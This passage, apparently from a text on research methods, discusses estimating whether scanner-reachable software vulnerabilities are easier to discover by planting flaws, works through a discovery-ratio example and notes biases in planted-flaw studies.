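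All three records start with flaws that somebody has found, so they can't show whether reachable flaws are easier to discover. Researchers can test this by planting flaws. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes proposals to insert vulnerabilities and measure how many the testers find, or to leave known ones unfixed and see whether a second team finds them. If researchers found 12 of 20 planted flaws that a scanner could reach and six of 20 that it couldn't, the discovery ratio would be 2. Multiplying this by the firm's ratio of 1/2 for publication after discovery would give *r* = 1, so the recount's 14% would need no correction.

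However, planted flaws are often easier to find than real ones, and researchers who know a product contains 40 of them will search longer than usual. They may also be more willing to wait overnight for an email to be indexed, which would make the unreachable flaws look easier to discover than they are.
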